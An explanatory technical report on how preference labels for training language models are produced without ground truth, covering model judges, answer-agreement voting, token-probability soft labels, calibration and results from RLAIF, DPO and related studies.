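# Preference labels without ground truth: model judges, answer agreement and token probabilities

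## What a preference label is, and when no one can check it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text over a very large collection of writing, then to imitate good answers, and then on comparisons, in which one of two answers to the same prompt is marked as better. They use comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026).

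The unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers. The preference label marks which answer was chosen and which was rejected. In one pair from the survey, the prompt was a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the annotator preferred that answer. A label can be hard, marking one answer as better, or soft, giving each answer a probability of being better, such as 0.6 and 0.4.

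Anyone can check the South African label against the facts. The ground truth for a label is a trusted correct answer or a trusted human judgement. A label taken from the ground truth is a gold label, and label accuracy is the share of labels that agree with the ground truth. Checking becomes difficult when no ground truth is available and a model has to supply the labels, sometimes the same model that will train on them.

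### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

Models read and write tokens, which are short strings such as a word, part of a word or a number. At each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the logits to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results. This gives the token probability, which is the probability of a token given all the text before it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003.

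The model then draws the next token at random from these probabilities. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how adventurous the draw is, by dividing every logit by *T* first:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature *T* = 1, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The most likely token's probability rises to 0.87 at *T* = 0.5 and drops to 0.51 at *T* = 2. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled eight answers per maths problem at *T* = 0.7, then eight more at *T* = 1.2 when they wanted more variety among the wrong answers.

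A model samples its answers at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. This report's running example is an arithmetic question with eight sampled answers. Five give 42 as the final answer, two give 40 and one gives 36. The labeller does not know which answer is right.

A model's probabilities can be read as its chance of being right only if it is well calibrated, meaning that about eight in ten of the answers to which it gives 0.8 are correct. Jiang, Araki and colleagues tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) and found them poorly calibrated. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues asked a much larger model whether proposed answers were true or false, and found its probabilities quite well calibrated. Models trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but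 a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, so the problem must have been mostly overconfidence.

Calibration alone is not enough for preference labelling. A model that gives every answer a 0.6 probability of being correct, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but can't rank any answer above another.

### How a label becomes a training signal

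The older route from labels to training goes through a reward model, a language model whose output layer developers have replaced with one that produces a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*), for prompt *x* and answer *y*. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, connects these scores to labels:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

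The left side is the probability that a rater prefers the first answer. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change this probability, as Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For example, scores of 2.0 and 1.6 give 0.60, and so do 102.0 and 101.6. The reward model learns by minimising −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l)), where *y*_w is the chosen answer and *y*_l the rejected one.

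With a hard label, this loss always falls as the gap Δ between the two scores widens. With a soft label of 0.6, the loss becomes −0.6 log σ(Δ) − 0.4 log σ(−Δ), which is lowest at Δ of about 0.41, where σ(Δ) is 0.6, and rises if the gap widens further. Lee, Phatale and colleagues trained their reward model on soft labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues compared both kinds of label for harmlessness and got much better results from soft labels, which they attributed to fairly good calibration. When the labelling model wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities tended to be close to 0 or 1, and they got better results by clamping them to between 0.4 and 0.6.

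Reinforcement learning then uses the scores. The policy (the model in training) samples answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the policy close to a frozen reference copy of itself:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here π_θ is the policy, π_ref is the reference, *D*_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β is the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards answers unlike any the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's scores for those answers are unreliable.

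Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The best possible policy under the objective above takes the reference's probability for each answer, multiplies it by *e* to the power *r*/β, and rescales. Solve that for *r*, and the reward of an answer equals β log(π_θ/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the extra term cancels, and the labels can train the policy directly:

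$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The expectation is taken over the preference pairs. At the start the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on a pair is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.5 and the policy comes to give the chosen answer twice its old probability and the rejected answer half, the loss falls to 0.41. The loss compares the policy's probabilities with the ones it started with. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that both answers can lose probability while the ratio of chosen to rejected still rises, and that the policy may still give the rejected answer the higher probability.

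The loss does not depend on whether *y*_w really is the better answer, so a wrong label produces a normal update in the wrong direction. The weighting makes this a little worse, because pairs that the policy currently orders against the label get larger updates. This is desirable when the label is right, but when it is wrong, a policy that has already moved towards the better answer gets a larger update away from it.

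Some methods skip pairs and run reinforcement learning on a score for each answer. Lee and colleagues also tried having a model rate each answer from 1 to 10. They averaged the ten possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities, and rescaled the result to between −1 and 1. In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo and colleagues treated the most frequent answer as correct, so in the running example five answers would earn a reward of 1 and three a reward of 0. These scores still imply a preference label for any two answers that score differently, and that label can be wrong too.

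### Three ways for ground truth to be missing

People say "no ground truth" about quite different situations, and an accurate label means something different in each.

**A correct answer exists, but nobody knows it.** *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 500 such questions, drawn from about three million unanswered questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The selected questions were at least two years old, had many views and votes, still had no answer, and passed further filtering by models and people. A label comparing two answers to such a question is accurate if it agrees with the fact, so label accuracy has a definite value, but nobody can compute it. *UQ* instead tests its checking methods on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers, and then on 30 Stack Exchange questions with accepted answers. The methods' performance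 on the exam carried over to these 30 questions, but so small a sample is weak evidence that the methods work on the 500 unanswered ones.

In the running example, eight answers make 28 pairs, and the final answers differ in 17 of them. If 42 is correct, 15 of the 17 pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the other two pair 40 with 36, both wrong. If the correct answer is 38, both answers are wrong in all 17 pairs, so no preference label on them is accurate about correctness. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in its theory by allowing only two possible answers, one of which must be right, but that assumption doesn't hold for real arithmetic problems.

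Much of the experimental evidence comes from simulations of this situation. Prasad and colleagues trained a model without the answers to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, then used the answers to measure the result. This is a sensible design, because they could not have measured the result without answers. But people have already solved these problems, and the answers were not wholly absent from the process, since the team used a held-back portion of them to choose a filtering threshold and to decide which version of the model to keep.

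**Experts could establish the answer, but they cost too much.** Accuracy here means agreement with the verdict an expert would give, and a developer can estimate it by paying experts to judge a random sample of pairs. Lee and colleagues estimate that model labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, add that reliable answers become harder to get, whatever the price, as models approach or pass human experts in specialised fields.

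**There is no single correct answer.** One reader may prefer the shorter of two decent summaries of the same post, while another prefers the more complete one, so accuracy can only mean agreement with a particular group of people. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy this way by converting each soft label into a hard one and counting how often it matched the human rater's choice.

A labeller's agreement with human preferences has a ceiling below 100% when people disagree with each other. If 70 of 100 readers prefer the first summary, the best possible label agrees with 70 of them, so a labeller that scores 70% on such pairs may have made no mistakes. Wills and colleagues generalise this. If η is the probability that a person prefers the first answer in a pair, the highest achievable agreement is the average, over all pairs, of the larger of η and 1 − η. For summaries, Lee and colleagues kept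 only the pairs on which the human raters were highly confident, which raises the ceiling but leaves out the cases where people are unsure.

Group preferences can also be circular, with most readers preferring summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. Bradley-Terry scores cannot reproduce this, because the score differences for those three pairs add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. Wills and colleagues show that a larger model does not remove this mismatch.

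### Where the labels come from instead

One substitute for ground truth is a judge, a language model prompted to score or compare answers. To compare two answers, the developer shows the judge the question and both answers, then reads its verdict token, such as "1" or "2". The probabilities of those two tokens, rescaled to add up to one, make a soft label. In the running example, a judge might see one of the answers ending in 42 next to the one ending in 36, both with their working, and could spot a mistake in either. A judge doesn't need a fixed final answer, so it can also label summaries. Researchers disagree about how well models can spot such mistakes. Prasad and colleagues cite earlier findings that models struggle to evaluate their own answers to hard problems, while Nie and colleagues found that, as models improve, their accuracy at checking other models' answers rises faster than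 their accuracy at answering.

Labels can also come from agreement among sampled answers. In the running example, 42 has a vote share of five eighths, so a labeller that goes by votes would prefer an answer ending in 42 to one ending in 40 or 36. The idea comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), who conjectured that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, reach the same final answer more often than incorrect ones do. The method needs final answers that a program can compare, so it works for arithmetic but not for summaries. If the model makes one particular mistake more often than it answers correctly, sampling more answers makes a wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

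The remaining source of labels is the model's own token probabilities. A confidence score such as self-certainty, which measures how far the next-token distributions are from uniform, gives each of the eight answers its own number. Unlike votes, it can rank the five answers ending in 42 among themselves. It can also rank the lone 36 first, if the distributions for that answer were especially far from uniform. He et al. class both votes and confidence as signals from inside the model, and report that training on either for long enough ends in collapse, where the self-made reward keeps rising while accuracy falls.

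These methods developed from one another within a few years. Self-consistency appeared in March 2022 as a way to answer questions without any training. That December, *Constitutional AI* used preference labels from a model. In 2023 Lee and colleagues trained one summarization policy on a model's labels and another on human labels, and found that human raters liked the two equally well. In 2024 Prasad and colleagues turned votes into preference pairs. In 2025 *TTRL* used the vote itself as the reward, and a month later Zhao and colleagues replaced the vote with self-certainty in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*.

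## Asking a model which answer is better

A judge's labels depend on how the developer words the question. Lee and colleagues built their prompt from four parts. The first was a preamble that introduced the task and gave instructions. The second, which was optional, was a few worked examples, each with a text, two answers and the correct label. The third was the text and the two answers that needed a label, and the fourth was an ending such as "Preferred Response=". The natural next token after that ending is "1" or "2", so the developer knows where the verdict will appear.

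### Instructions and criteria

The criteria go in the preamble. Lee and colleagues compared a bare preamble, which did little more than ask which answer was better, with a detailed one that resembled the instructions human annotators get. The detailed version raised agreement with human raters on summaries from 76.1% to 77.4%, but made almost no difference for helpful dialogue (67.8% against 67.6%). Adding eight worked examples lowered agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%. In case they had picked a bad example, the team also tried ten different ones singly, and none beat the prompt without examples. Only the harmlessness task gained from examples, with agreement rising from 69.4% to 72.1% when the prompt included two.

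More recent judges are still sensitive to the wording of the prompt. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes a typical pairwise prompt. The model must act as a strict preference judge, decide which response is better for the user's request based on helpfulness, correctness, harmlessness and instruction following, and give a verdict of A, B or tie in a fixed format. Switching four locally run judges to a different template changed 32.9% of their individual verdicts on average. Formatting errors can't explain this, since fewer than one verdict in a thousand failed to parse under either template.

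In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), judges scored solutions to research-level maths problems under three different prompts, and the rankings barely changed, with rank correlations between 0.91 and 0.96 (1 would mean an identical order). This is compatible with the first result, because each score was an average over 64 calls, which removes most of the noise of a single verdict. A ranking of many solutions can also stay nearly the same while close neighbours swap places. A developer who labels each pair with one call should expect something nearer to the first result.

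The wording of the prompt also affects how often a judge declares a tie. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) used three slightly different prompts to have Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of translations that human raters had considered equally good. The model declared a tie in 12.4% of cases with one prompt and in 37.6% with another, so a developer who drops tied pairs from the training set would drop about three times as many of these pairs with the second prompt. Allowing ties did, however, reduce position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of the order in which the answers appear.

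### One answer, two answers or the whole list

A pointwise judge scores each answer on its own, a pairwise judge picks the better of two, and a listwise judge ranks all of them at once. For the eight answers in the running example, pointwise judging takes eight calls and listwise judging takes one. Comparing every pair takes 56, because there are 28 pairs and a careful developer submits each pair in both orders.

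Pointwise scores take little compute, and because all the answers sit on one scale, they can never rank A over B, B over C and C over A. But they bunch up. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, judges from the Qwen family gave most solutions close to 10 out of 10, which leaves little to rank them by, while judges from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family used most of the scale. A score of 7 can also mean different things to different raters. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) chose pairwise questions for this reason in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Their dataset mixed labels from people and models, and they thought it impractical to hold both to one scoring standard.

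Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the formats on RewardBench and MT-Bench, two collections of answer pairs with known preferences. GPT-4o's best agreement with the RewardBench labels was 90.5% when it ranked pairs and 88.0% when it scored answers separately. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, did better with separate scores, at 79.3% against 74.2%. They think seeing the second answer helps a judge more than it distracts it only if the judge is fairly capable.

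Llama, the smaller model, was less accurate when it had more options for stating a preference. Its accuracy on pairs was 74.2% when it could only pick a winner, 73.2% with a tie option and 70.0% with five grades, from much better to much worse.

GPT-4o was surprisingly good at ranking a whole list of answers at once. On MT-Bench, it reached 86.8% accuracy when the prompt asked directly for an ordered list, compared with about 83% when it scored each answer separately. Asking it to write out every pairwise comparison before the list lowered accuracy to 83.7%. The direct list also showed the most position bias of the listwise methods. Wang and colleagues tried lists only with GPT-4o, so their results are weak evidence for using lists with smaller judges.

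A judge can score one answer higher but choose the other in a head-to-head comparison. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses this to test judges without ground truth, counting a judgement as consistent if the answer with the higher average score also wins the head-to-head comparison. A judge can pass this test and still be wrong both times.

### From scores to pairs: a 2026 recipe

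DPO trains on preference pairs, so a developer with pointwise scores has to convert them into pairs. In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) give a complete recipe for doing this, which they used for a family of open Japanese language models.

For each prompt, they sampled four answers at temperature 1.0 from a model already trained to imitate good answers. The judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored each answer separately. Its prompt listed six criteria (usefulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and specificity) and required a brief justification followed by a whole number from 1 to 10. The judge also received the model's reasoning before its final answer. The prompt instructed the judge to use that reasoning only to look for errors and contradictions, and to lower the score for needless repetition but never for brevity. A separate prompt, with a scale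 from 1 to 5, covered safety.

The highest-scoring answer then became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. If several answers tied for the top score, a random draw picked one of them. If several tied for the bottom score, the draw kept up to two, each of which made a pair with the chosen answer. Three filters followed:

- The best answer had to score above 6 for helpfulness, or above 3 for safety.
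- The gap between best and worst had to be at least two points for helpfulness, or one for safety.
- Neither answer could be more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

Suppose four of the answers in the running example go through this procedure. The judge gives 8 and 7 to two answers ending in 42, 8 to one ending in 40, and 3 to one ending in 36. The gap is five points, so the prompt is kept and the answer ending in 36 becomes the rejected one. The chosen answer is either one ending in 42 or the one ending in 40, depending on the draw. If 42 is correct and the answer ending in 40 is drawn, both answers in the pair are wrong. If the scores had been 8, 8, 7 and 7, the gap would have been too small and the prompt would have produced no pair.

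The gap filter makes sense because a one-point difference on a whole-number scale can easily be noise. The minimum score keeps the model from learning to imitate the least bad of four bad answers. It also removes prompts that the model never answers well, which may be the ones it has most to learn from. The length filter is there because judges tend to favour longer answers. The recipe produced 154,561 pairs for the smaller of the two models and 144,131 for the larger.

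The judge, gpt-oss-120b, had also written most of the answers that the models first learned to imitate, so it was scoring text close to its own style, which could bias its judgments. Both answers in a pair came from the same student, though, which should limit any bias. The finished larger model scored 7.82 out of 10 on a Japanese version of MT-Bench, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, against 7.33 for OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b. Those scores come after every stage of training, so we can't tell from them how much the judge's pairs contributed.

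### Reading the probabilities behind the verdict

The LLM-jp-4 recipe uses the number that the judge prints. A developer who can see the token probabilities can get more out of the same call. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the calculation for a judge that answers yes or no, and it works the same way for a choice between A and B:

$$P(A)=\frac{\sum_{v\in V_A} q(v)}{\sum_{v\in V_A} q(v)+\sum_{v\in V_B} q(v)}$$

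Here *q* is the judge's probability distribution over the next token at the point where the verdict belongs. *V*_A is the set of tokens that spell a verdict for A, such as "A" and "a", and *V*_B is the same for B. Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.55, "a" has 0.01 and "B" has 0.14, while tokens that aren't verdicts share the remaining 0.30. Then *P*(A) is 0.56/0.70, or 0.80. The printed verdict would be "A" whether *P*(A) were 0.51, 0.80 or 0.99.

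The formula still returns a confident-looking number when most of the probability goes to tokens that aren't verdicts, so the denominator is worth checking. Some commercial services also return probabilities only for the 20 most likely tokens. If "B" falls outside that list, the formula gives A a probability of exactly 1, when the true figure is high but below 1.

**Averaging over both orders.** Suppose a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.80 when A stands first and 0.45 when A stands second. Its printed verdict is A in the first order and B in the second, so a developer who reads only the text has to call the pair a tie or throw it away. The average of the two probabilities, 0.625, is a usable soft label that mildly favors A. Lee and colleagues made their labels this way, with two calls for every pair.

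Averaging the two probabilities removes position bias only approximately. If being listed first adds a fixed amount to an answer's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other answer's), averaging the log-odds removes the bias exactly. In this example, that gives a probability of 0.64, slightly more than the 0.625 from averaging the probabilities.

Averaging before picking a winner matters much more. Wang and colleagues tested both ways with Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote out its reasoning and then chose better, equal or worse. Accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they took the most likely verdict from each order and then combined the two, and 73.1% when they averaged the two distributions first and then took the most likely verdict. Both methods give the same winner when the two orders agree, so the whole gain comes from pairs where the verdict changed with the order.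 On those pairs, the two verdicts differed in strength, and the stronger one was often right.

The same idea works for pointwise scores, where the mean score can separate two answers that have the same most likely score. Suppose a judge gives answer A a score of 7 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4, and gives answer B a score of 7 with probability 0.6 and 6 with probability 0.4. The most likely score (the mode) is 7 for both, so the printed scores tie. The mean score is 7.4 for A and 6.6 for B, so A is preferred.

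The two distributions can also give a soft label. If we draw one score at random from each, A's is higher with probability 0.64 and the two are equal with probability 0.36. Counting a tie as half a win gives A a label of 0.82.

Direct RLAIF, the version of reinforcement learning in which Lee and colleagues used a judge's ratings as rewards, relies on the mean:

$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

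*P*(*i* | *y*, *x*) is the probability of the token for rating *i*, rescaled so that the ten probabilities add up to one. If the final rescaling to between −1 and 1 is linear, the reward is (*s* − 5.5)/4.5, and the two answers above get rewards of 0.42 and 0.24. With the printed scores, both would get 0.33, and the rewards would not push the policy towards A.

Wang and colleagues compared the mean with the mode using four judges, five sets of pairs and three question formats (separate scores, two scores in one prompt, and a choice between two answers), each with and without written reasoning. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of the 120 resulting cases. These cases share the same judges and pairs, so they are far from independent, but the pattern is consistent enough to be convincing.

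Most of the mean score's advantage over the most likely score comes from ties, which count as half a point in the accuracy measure. On RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 72.2% with the most likely score from 1 to 9 and 79.3% with the mean, a gap of 7.1 percentage points. The most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs, and on those pairs the mean picked the right answer 69% of the time (counting any remaining ties as half). Breaking these ties therefore accounts for 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or about 6.7 points, of the gap. For GPT-4o, the tie rate was 17% and the gap was 4 points.

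Using a finer scale, with 99 points instead of 9, barely helped the mode. Llama still tied on 24% of pairs, and GPT-4o's tie rate rose to 20%. Adjusting the mean to lower an answer's score when the judge assigned some probability to a much lower one raised Llama's accuracy slightly, from 79.3% to 79.9%.

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found, with other judges and datasets, that using the whole distribution of scores usually beat using the single printed score. The best range of scores varied by judge and dataset, so developers can't safely use one scale everywhere. The paper's method combines the distributions of several judges, with weights that depend on the example. It beat the strongest single judge in 12 of 16 settings.

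### Whether the judge should reason first

Lee and colleagues had the judge reason before deciding. They first asked the model to explain which summary was better and why, then pasted the explanation back into the prompt, added the usual ending and read the probabilities of "1" and "2". This raised agreement with human raters by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points on all three tasks when they used the bare preamble, but the results were mixed with the detailed one.

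Wang and colleagues got a less encouraging result. With mean scores, judges were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. Choosing between two answers was different, and there reasoning usually helped. This table gives the accuracy of two of their judges on RewardBench, in percent:

| Judge and question | Most likely, with reasoning | Mean, with reasoning | Most likely, no reasoning | Mean, no reasoning |
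|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, separate scores | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o, choice of two | 88.4 | 88.6 | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, separate scores | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choice of two | 68.9 | 74.2 | 58.9 | 68.6 |

The harm seems to arise because reasoning narrows the judge's distribution over scores. Before writing anything, a judge may put some probability on several scores. After writing an argument that favours a 7, it puts almost all the probability on 7, so the mean adds little to the printed score. Wang and colleagues found that, on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. For choices between two answers, it fell from 0.065 to 0.002, so the distribution added almost nothing to the printed verdict.

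Small judges do worse overall on direct comparisons when they skip the reasoning. Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained specifically for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench pairs, well below what coin flips would achieve. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found a similar pattern with newer models. On its harder pairs, weaker judges such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent without reasoning, while a few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved slightly. On its easier pairs, even many strong judges became less consistent. That study measured consistency, so it doesn't show which verdicts were right.

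Wang and colleagues tried only one way of asking for reasoning in each format, and their judges were models from 2024 that wrote a short explanation. Developers have since trained judges to reason at length before giving a verdict. Liu and colleagues collected published scores for several of these judges while evaluating Skywork-Reward-V2 in 2025. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small differences in content and ignores differences in style, the best versions of three reasoning judges, RM-R1, J1 and EvalPlanner, scored between 82% and 84%, against 73.1% for GPT-4o. The advantage disappeared on JudgeBench, which uses difficult pairs. J1 scored 60.0% and EvalPlanner 56.6%, against 59.8% for GPT-4o. These judges started from different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reasoning, but it suggests that training a judge to reason had not made it reliable on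 hard pairs by the middle of 2025.

Reasoning judges also need a different way to get soft labels. Dadkhahi and colleagues note that once such a judge has finished reasoning, its verdict distribution is sharply peaked, so the token probabilities add little. The uncertainty is in the reasoning, which may differ from one run to the next, so they sample several lines of reasoning, half with each order of the answers, and count the verdicts.

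A simple majority would treat a 5-to-4 split and a 9-to-0 split as the same label. Their method keeps the difference by turning the votes for each answer, *c*₊ and *c*₋, into a margin:

$$s=\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{c_+ + 1}{c_- + 1}$$

Adding one to each vote count keeps the result finite when an answer gets no votes. A model of paired comparisons that allows for ties then converts the margin into probabilities. With no ties and no further adjustment, a 5-to-4 vote becomes a soft label of 6/11, or 0.55, and a 9-to-0 vote becomes 10/11, or 0.91.

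The full method also learns from labelled examples how much weight to give the margin and how often the judge should call a tie. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, error was measured as the average distance from the correct label, with labels coded as −1, 0 or 1. With 12 verdicts per pair on a set of factual questions, the error was 0.65 for majority voting and 0.45 for the full method. Majority voting even got slightly worse on all six tasks from RewardBench 2 when the number of verdicts rose from 4 to 12. Lee and colleagues had already found that averaging over several sampled explanations lowered their judge's agreement with people. More reasoning samples from the same judge therefore don't guarantee a better label. The full method used them well, but it needed a small set of trusted labels, which a developer without ground truth may not have.

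### Whether a 0.8 means 0.8

A reward model trained on soft labels learns how large the gap between two answers should be, so the calibration of the verdict probabilities matters. For questions of taste, *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines the target probability as the share of people who would prefer the answer. If 70 of 100 readers prefer the first summary, a judge that gives it 0.99 picks the right winner but overstates that share by 29 percentage points.

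In the clearest recent test, a judge's raw verdict probabilities were poorly calibrated. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) sorted 490 pairs into five groups by the probability that the judge's verdict tokens gave to answer A, then compared each group's average probability with how often A won. The average was 0.98 in the highest group, where A won 61% of the time, and 0.03 in the lowest, where A won 31% of the time. The mean error over the five groups was 0.27.

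Such labels can harm training. The reward model fits a soft label of 0.98 by putting a gap of 3.9 between the two scores, since σ(3.9) is about 0.98. For 0.61, the right gap is only 0.45. A higher temperature would shrink the first gap towards the second, but it can't fix groups that are in the wrong order. A won 57% of the pairs in the group that averaged 0.31 and only 36% in the group that averaged 0.69. That reversal could be partly chance, because these distributions tend to be peaked, so the middle groups may be small.

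The same experiment also asked the judge to write a probability in its answer. This worked better, with a mean error of 0.12, although the stated probabilities still overshot. When the judge wrote a probability between 0.8 and 1.0, the average was 0.88, but A won only 76% of the time. The paper's explanation is that token probabilities show the model's confidence after it has committed to an answer format. That fits the narrowing that Wang and colleagues saw after written reasoning.

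Averaging over both orders helps here too. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) computes the entropy of the averaged probability. Entropy measures uncertainty and is highest when the probability is 0.5. In the example above, 0.80 alone has an entropy of 0.72 bits, while the average of 0.625 has 0.95 bits, close to the maximum of 1, so the contradiction between the two orders raises the measured uncertainty. Across several benchmarks, this measure was better calibrated than the usual confidence scores and better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

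SCOPE then accepts only the verdicts whose uncertainty falls below a threshold. With a target of at most 10% errors among the accepted verdicts, the actual rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%, and the method accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler baselines under the same limit. The error limit is guaranteed only if new pairs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Discarding uncertain verdicts suits preference labelling, since prompts are usually plentiful and a small set of cleaner pairs may well be more useful than a large noisy one.

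This is consistent with the advice to use the mean instead of the printed score. A probability can be useful for ranking even when its value is far off, and Wang and colleagues mostly tested ranking. A developer who trains on soft labels also needs the values to be accurate, which is why *Constitutional AI* clamps the probabilities.

### What training on judge labels achieved

*Constitutional AI* was the first large demonstration, in 2022. For each prompt that tried to elicit something harmful, the team sampled two answers and asked a model to choose between them in a multiple-choice question. Each question included a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, such as choosing the less harmful response. The model's normalised probabilities for the two options became the label. These labels covered only harmlessness, and people still labelled helpfulness. Lee and colleagues point out that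 the experiment never compared model labels with human labels for the same task.

Lee and colleagues made that comparison in 2023. They trained some reward models on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, and others on human labels. They then used the reward models to train copies of a much smaller model that had only learned to imitate good answers. On summaries, human raters preferred the copy trained with model labels to the original 71% of the time, and the copy trained with human labels 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Model labels did better on harmlessness. Raters judged 88% of the resulting answers harmless, compared with 76% for human labels and 64% for the original model. Both kinds of training made answers longer, which can sway raters, but both still beat the original model after a correction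 for length.

On summaries, the large judge agreed with the human choice on 78.0% of pairs, while earlier work had found that human annotators agreed with each other on 73% to 77%. A mid-sized version of the judge agreed with the human choice on 73.8% of pairs and the smallest on 62.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Raters still preferred a policy trained with a judge of the smallest size to the starting policy 68% of the time. Training on many noisy labels can apparently still improve a policy, as long as the errors don't all point the same way. Label accuracy still matters, since in a separate test of two policies, the one with more accurate labels won significantly more often.

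Direct RLAIF used the small judge's mean rating as the reward, without labels or a reward model. On summaries, raters preferred the resulting policy to the starting point 74% of the time, and to the policy trained with a reward model based on the same small judge 60% of the time. The advantage over the reward model may be partly because the policy drifts away from the answers the reward model learned from. Scoring each new answer directly avoids this problem, but requires calling the judge at every step. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and the trained policy still won 66% of comparisons with the starting point.

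*Self-Rewarding Language Models*, by Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), let the judge change during training. One model, built on Llama 2 70B, wrote four answers to each prompt, then followed a scoring prompt to give each answer up to five points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The best and worst answers formed a pair, much as in LLM-jp-4. After a round of DPO, the updated model wrote and scored the answers for the next round. Over two such rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, and its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. However, GPT-4 decided the win rates, so much of the evidence for letting a model label its own data depends on another model's judgement.

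Later work has mostly tried to give judges more information. For Skywork-Reward-V2, a model wrote a guideline for each pair, describing what a good answer to that prompt should do. The judges also saw similar pairs that people had already labelled. Several strong models then voted, first within each model and then across models, to reduce the influence of any single one. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the resulting data, reached 73.4% on JudgeBench, well above the reasoning judges of the time. People had checked the labels and edited the guidelines for a trusted portion of the data. Liu and colleagues found that this human work contributed to the result, so their method still needs some ground truth, though less of it.

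Rubric-based rewards take the same idea into reinforcement learning. A rubric is a checklist for one prompt, with a weight for each item. The judge decides whether an answer meets each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items that it meets:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

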